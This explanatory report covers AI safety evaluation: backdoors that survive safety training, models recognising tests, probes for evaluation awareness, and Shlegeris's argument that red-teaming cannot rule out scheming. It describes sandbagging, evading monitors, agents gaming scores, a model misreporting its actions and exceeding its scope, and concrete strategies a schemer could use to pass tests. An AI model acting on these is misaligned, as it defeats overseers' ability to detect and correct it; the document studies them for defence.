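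| | $w_1$ after the step | $w_2$ after the step | New $f(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second version | 9.99 | −0.9 | −8.99 |

The first version moves slightly towards the target, while the second goes far past it. Having many hidden units leaves enough freedom to choose parameters that produce a particular forbidden response. The number of forbidden responses a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

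The researchers then built such models by training two chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The altered 3-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 95% of the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests before that step and to 8.5% after it. The unaltered model stayed at about 97%. In other versions, the step made the model answer trivia questions dishonestly or reveal information it had seemed to forget.

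The effect carried over to different examples from the same collection, and mostly to a second collection of general instructions. One step on mathematics problems hardly triggered it. With a step size of 0.00001, the researchers couldn't build a working version.

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Unlike the theorem's networks, their chat models also didn't behave exactly like the originals, so a thorough enough test might in principle have exposed them. The theorem applies only to testers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. In the two-number example, anyone who could read the weights would notice the difference at once.

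A developer who updates a model can test it again afterwards, or try the update on a copy first. This is harder when other people fine-tune an openly released model, or when a model keeps learning during use. In those cases, the version that passed the original developer's tests is no longer the one in use.

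## Models that recognise tests or hide their failures

Adversarial training relies on a model behaving similarly in tests and in use. If the model can tell the two apart, training on the failures that testers catch may teach it to recognise tests better instead of removing the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability $m$ when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. Let $s$ be the chance that it recognises a test, and $f$ the chance that it mistakes real use for one. Its failure rates are then

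$$(1-s)\,m\ \text{ in tests} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-f)\,m\ \text{ in use}$$

With $m=10\%$, $s=50\%$ and $f=5\%$, the model fails 5% of the time in tests and 9.5% of the time in use. Suppose the developer then trains on the failures until the rate in tests falls to 0.2%. Training may have lowered $m$ to 0.4%, which makes the rate in use 0.38%, or it may have raised $s$ to 98%, which leaves the rate in use at 9.5%. The failure rate in use is 25 times higher in the second case, although the test score is the same. The training loss covers only test inputs, so it doesn't favour lowering $m$ over raising $s$, and the outcome depends on which change the network learns more easily.

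### A planted behaviour that survived safety training

In the Sleeper Agents study of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better. The models had learned to recognise their trigger more exactly. This can happen because an adversary that doesn't know the trigger finds only inputs that resemble it. Training on those inputs teaches the model to ignore them, but the real trigger still works.

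The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception, reasoning that if training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is unlikely to remove deception that arises by itself. That doesn't follow, because direct training on a trigger may fix a behaviour more firmly than ordinary training would by accident. But an accidental behaviour might also be harder to remove, for instance if it relies on the same mechanisms as useful abilities. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but doesn't estimate how often models acquire one.

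Later experiments with planted triggers have had mixed results. Latent adversarial training greatly weakened several keyword triggers without fully removing them, and Canale found that removal was much easier when the developer knew the trigger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) sets a harder test. Its model answers every question with a declaration of hatred when the prompt contains a deployment marker. While the backdoor is being planted, an extra loss trains the model to represent that declaration differently from the same words in an ordinary answer, so that the backdoor uses a separate mechanism. The defence counts as successful only if the answer no longer contains the word "hate", which is a stricter criterion than the original study used.

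### Suppressed for how long

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a developer who has already seen a bad behaviour and wants to remove it. They trained two models, with 20 billion and 4 billion parameters, to follow false hints on multiple-choice questions. For example, if the prompt included a claim that a senior researcher had answered E, the models picked E.

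They then tried several ways to suppress the habit. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a hint changed a right answer to the planted wrong one, and the percentage of questions with a hint that were answered correctly.

| Training after the planting | Misled, 20B | Accuracy, 20B | Misled, 4B | Accuracy, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| Worked examples with right answers | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
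| Unlearning | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning from half-finished bad answers | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

Unlearning trains a model to make its old bad answers less likely. On the smaller model, it scored best for resisting hints, but the model then answered fewer than one in 100 hinted questions correctly because it had stopped giving the hinted answer without returning to the correct one.

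Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reduce how often the smaller model picked the planted wrong answer. The method samples four answers to each question, gives +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one, and learns from the differences in reward within the group. If a model picks the planted answer 90% of the time, all four samples are the planted answer about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), and the model learns nothing from those groups. This may be why the method failed. After a short round of training on worked examples, reinforcement learning reduced the rate of planted answers to 1.3%, though accuracy on questions without hints fell somewhat.

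The last method in the table, PEARL, avoids the problem by starting training partway through a failure. The researchers save bad answers from the model with the planted habit and cut them off at random points. The model in training continues these partial answers and gets a reward for recovering. It therefore practises on states it would seldom reach by itself, much as models do in self-distillation with compliant openings.

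The researchers also checked whether the behaviour came back after further training, either on the data that had planted it or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Worked examples often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, so it was easy to bring back. In most settings, it returned least often after PEARL. PEARL did especially well on models trained on insecure code, which had become harmful in all kinds of conversation and might, for example, suggest expired medicines to a bored user. But on the smaller model with the hint habit, worked examples withstood heavy retraining on the original data better than PEARL did.

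If a behaviour returns after a little more training, it was suppressed rather than removed, so this is a useful check for any developer. The problem here was much easier than the one in Sleeper Agents, because the developer knew what the bad behaviour was and, in the case of the hints, what triggered it.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A model can show evaluation awareness by writing that it is probably being tested, or its activations can encode whether it is being tested without its output mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

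To find an internal signal, they reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at the last token of prompt $x$ in some layer. The average difference gives a direction:

$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big(a\big(x_i^{\text{user}}\big)-a\big(x_i^{\text{test}}\big)\Big)$$

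Projecting the activations for a new prompt onto $v$ gives a score, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test. The researchers scored prompts from real user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen benchmark question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen user prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark. The internal score didn't predict which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and overall it did about as well as a random direction. If the internal score does measure awareness, a developer who counts only written remarks could miss most of it.

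Benchmark questions differ from user conversations in topic and style, so the direction $v$ that separates them may partly reflect those differences. A control with random directions shows that not just any direction separates benchmark questions from conversations, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. The researchers got better evidence by pushing the activations towards the test side of $v$ in four of the models, which raised the judge's scores for awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore influences what the models write about tests, although strong pushes made some of them produce broken or empty answers.

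Heidari and colleagues also followed two models through their published training stages. The distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer with supervised fine-tuning, and stayed about the same after that. Remarks about tests kept becoming more common in the larger model, rising from 0.9% of answers after pretraining to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by keeping adversarial examples out of the later stages.

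### Whether awareness causes good behaviour

Evaluation awareness would be harmless if models behaved the same whether or not they noticed a test. Whether they do became a pressing question in September 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study of training against covert actions. Evaluation awareness rose with the training, which made the reduction in covert actions harder to interpret.

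To separate the two explanations, researchers can change a model's awareness of tests and observe its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues changed this awareness but measured only what the models wrote about tests. Anthropic measured behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and found that suppressing its awareness of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because altering activations can disturb other things the model does, and suppression may leave some awareness in place.

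Some tests have already become unreliable because models recognise them. In 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, including one about attempted murder, because the model often said that it recognised them. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues mention a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

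Newer system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing, describe the same problem alongside better scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures but also gave "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model mentioned tests more often than recent models had, but data from Petri suggested the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

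In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that the model did not always put this awareness or reasoning into words.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it is also better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. It escaped detection when OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's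 monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI obtained most of these findings by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence of ability rather than inclination. But the same ability would make the reassuring findings easier to fake. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI concedes in its system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". If the monitors raise half as many flags, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or some of its misbehaviour may have moved to where the monitors don't see it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

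### Shlegeris's argument about scheming

Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024 that behavioural red teaming may well produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, but probably can't produce very strong evidence that it isn't. He defines a schemer as a badly misaligned model that deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* sets out how much evidence a developer would need.

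Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a schemer. It wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models, which would leave a 1% chance of deploying a schemer. A pass must then be much more likely for an innocent model than for a schemer:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not a schemer})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{schemer})}=\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18$$

Shlegeris rounds this ratio, the Bayes factor, to 20. He thought red teaming might provide a factor of 2, which would only lower the probability of scheming from 20% to 11%. A technique that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a factor of only 9, so one plausible way for the test to fail, with a probability of 10%, is enough to leave a developer short of 20.

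He then gives two simple strategies that would let a schemer pass. One is to act only on inputs that nobody could have faked. An AI agent at a laboratory might wait until its context held a million tokens, including research papers from after its training, results of experiments it had run itself, and actions it recognised as typical of itself. Testers might be able to fabricate all that with great effort, but they could hardly be sure they had left no telltale signs. If they asked the suspect model to write the material, it could plant such signs deliberately.

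A model that can't recognise tests could still pass them by misbehaving on only a small, arbitrary share of inputs. Shlegeris supposes that a developer can test a model on only 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. If the model misbehaves so rarely that the expected number of failures during the test is 0.007, it passes more than 99% of the time. The expected number in deployment is then about seven, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%.

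He thinks searching harder with automated attacks doesn't solve the problem, because existing models are not robust. A strong enough attack will make almost any model misbehave, scheming or not. If the search finds nothing, the developer can't be sure it would have caught a schemer. If it finds something mildly bad, a model that isn't scheming might have made the same mistake. If it finds something terrible, the attack may just have confused the model. He sees the same difficulty with latent adversarial training.

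The argument also applies to adversarial training. A schemer that has trained on many artificial test inputs may learn to recognise them, or to be more careful whenever an input looks artificial. If it does, a later clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Developers can't easily give up such training, though, because they need it to defend against jailbreaks, and it makes their models look better in the tests that a worried regulator would ask for.

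All this depends on the model being able to devise such a strategy and follow it reliably, perhaps working it out again each time it runs. Shlegeris thought early transformative AI was fairly likely to be able to do this. He conceded that the weakest schemers might be careless and fall for simple traps, so he recommended some red teaming. But he thought a responsible developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into measures that limit what a scheming model can do.

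### Stronger evidence than a clean test

The most direct way to counter test recognition is to make tests more realistic. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the chance of recognising a test from 98% to 50% would raise the failure rate in tests from 0.2% to 5%, which testers could hardly miss. Kissane and colleagues showed that real system prompts and codebases made Petri's transcripts much harder to tell from ordinary use, though most still didn't pass as ordinary use. Shlegeris suggests red teaming monitors, the models that check another model's work, throughout deployment, because real inputs are then available. But realism offers little protection against a model that misbehaves on one input in a million, since that strategy doesn't depend on recognising tests.

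Evidence from inside the model could in principle deal with both strategies, because a model needs some internal machinery to carry out even a rare plan. The auditing games were somewhat encouraging, but the weak link that Heidari and colleagues found between activations and written remarks is less so. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone probably would not convince others that a model is misaligned, which is a problem for a developer who needs to justify an expensive decision to stop. Testers can still use a suspicious internal signal to decide where to look for behaviour that would convince people.

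Shlegeris recommends designing deployments so that a model can't do serious harm, such as escaping, without taking incriminating steps. A security flaw in a program could be an honest mistake, but not if the model also exploits the flaw, lies about the code's effects and leaves a message for another copy of itself. If there are also few opportunities to cause a catastrophe, a model can't pass up nearly all of them and still expect to cause one, so the rare-failure strategy stops working.

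Competence also matters when a developer argues that a model is too weak to scheme. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer might build a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Shlegeris, a co-author, considers arguments from inability or from control much more promising than arguments from clean behaviour. But an argument from inability assumes that the model did its best on the ability tests, and OpenAI's findings about sandbagging make that harder to take for granted with Astra.

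Tom Davidson, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, is more optimistic about catching schemers. He argues that if weak schemers behave well to avoid discovery, developers can have them do a great deal of intellectual work on tests for the next generation. A new model would then have to be much smarter than the model that designed the test to evade detection on its first attempt. This argument has some force, since a schemer is useful for as long as it works hard and honestly. It is weakest when the work is designing tests, because a schemer then has the most to gain from doing poor work and its overseers may find the flaws hardest to see.

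None of these replies provides a factor of 20 today. Several methods with different weaknesses could reach it together, because factors from independent evidence multiply. Five factors of 2, for example, make 32. But a model that recognises tests could pass several of them for that same reason, and the results would then not be independent evidence.

### Training on a failure or stopping to rethink

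A developer who finds that a model has lied or exceeded its authority can train on the failure or stop and look for the cause. Christiano warned that repeated selection might remove the failures that people can understand and leave those they can't, and he would have treated a potential catastrophe as a near miss. Shlegeris fears that a developer could hide bad results by training on the alarming examples and running the evaluation again. A retrained model will probably pass the old test whether the training removed the cause or only the symptom, so only a test that played no part in the training can help the developer tell which happened.

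*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the first option extensively and kept some tests separate. The study, published in August with two authors from Anthropic, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each failure. An agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score.

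The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

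Each of the ten failures had another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to examine further, and tested them with Petri, which they hadn't used to select any methods. The chosen methods did better than the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Varied tests seem to have made it harder to learn the tests instead of the behaviour.

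After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' methods also did better than the best of 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. No cheating run became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

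In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit.

The held-out checks partly address Christiano's worry, because they show that the methods did more than fit the benchmarks the agents optimised. But the small models in the main experiments probably had no plans to conceal, and a capable model that recognised tests in general would also do well on the unseen benchmark and on Petri. In the Opus trial and in runs on larger open models, the researchers rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on how well they can measure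 awareness. They didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also list unknown and rare failures as a problem for the approach, since an agent has no score to improve without a benchmark.

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to cancel the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back.

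Fixing another fault seems to have partly caused this failure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence can easily also reward ignoring limits.

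The decision shows that behavioural tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence about hidden failures, because testers could see this model misbehave. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, will keep the base model for further reinforcement learning. It responded similarly to the earlier Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks, tightened its isolation, monitoring and alignment thresholds, and restarted a large run on 28 August.

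Investigating the cause before training again is close to what Christiano asked for. How much it helps depends on whether OpenAI finds the cause and changes the training that produced it. If OpenAI instead trains against the failures its tests found, later good scores on those tests will be weaker evidence that the model is safe than the earlier bad scores were that it was dangerous.
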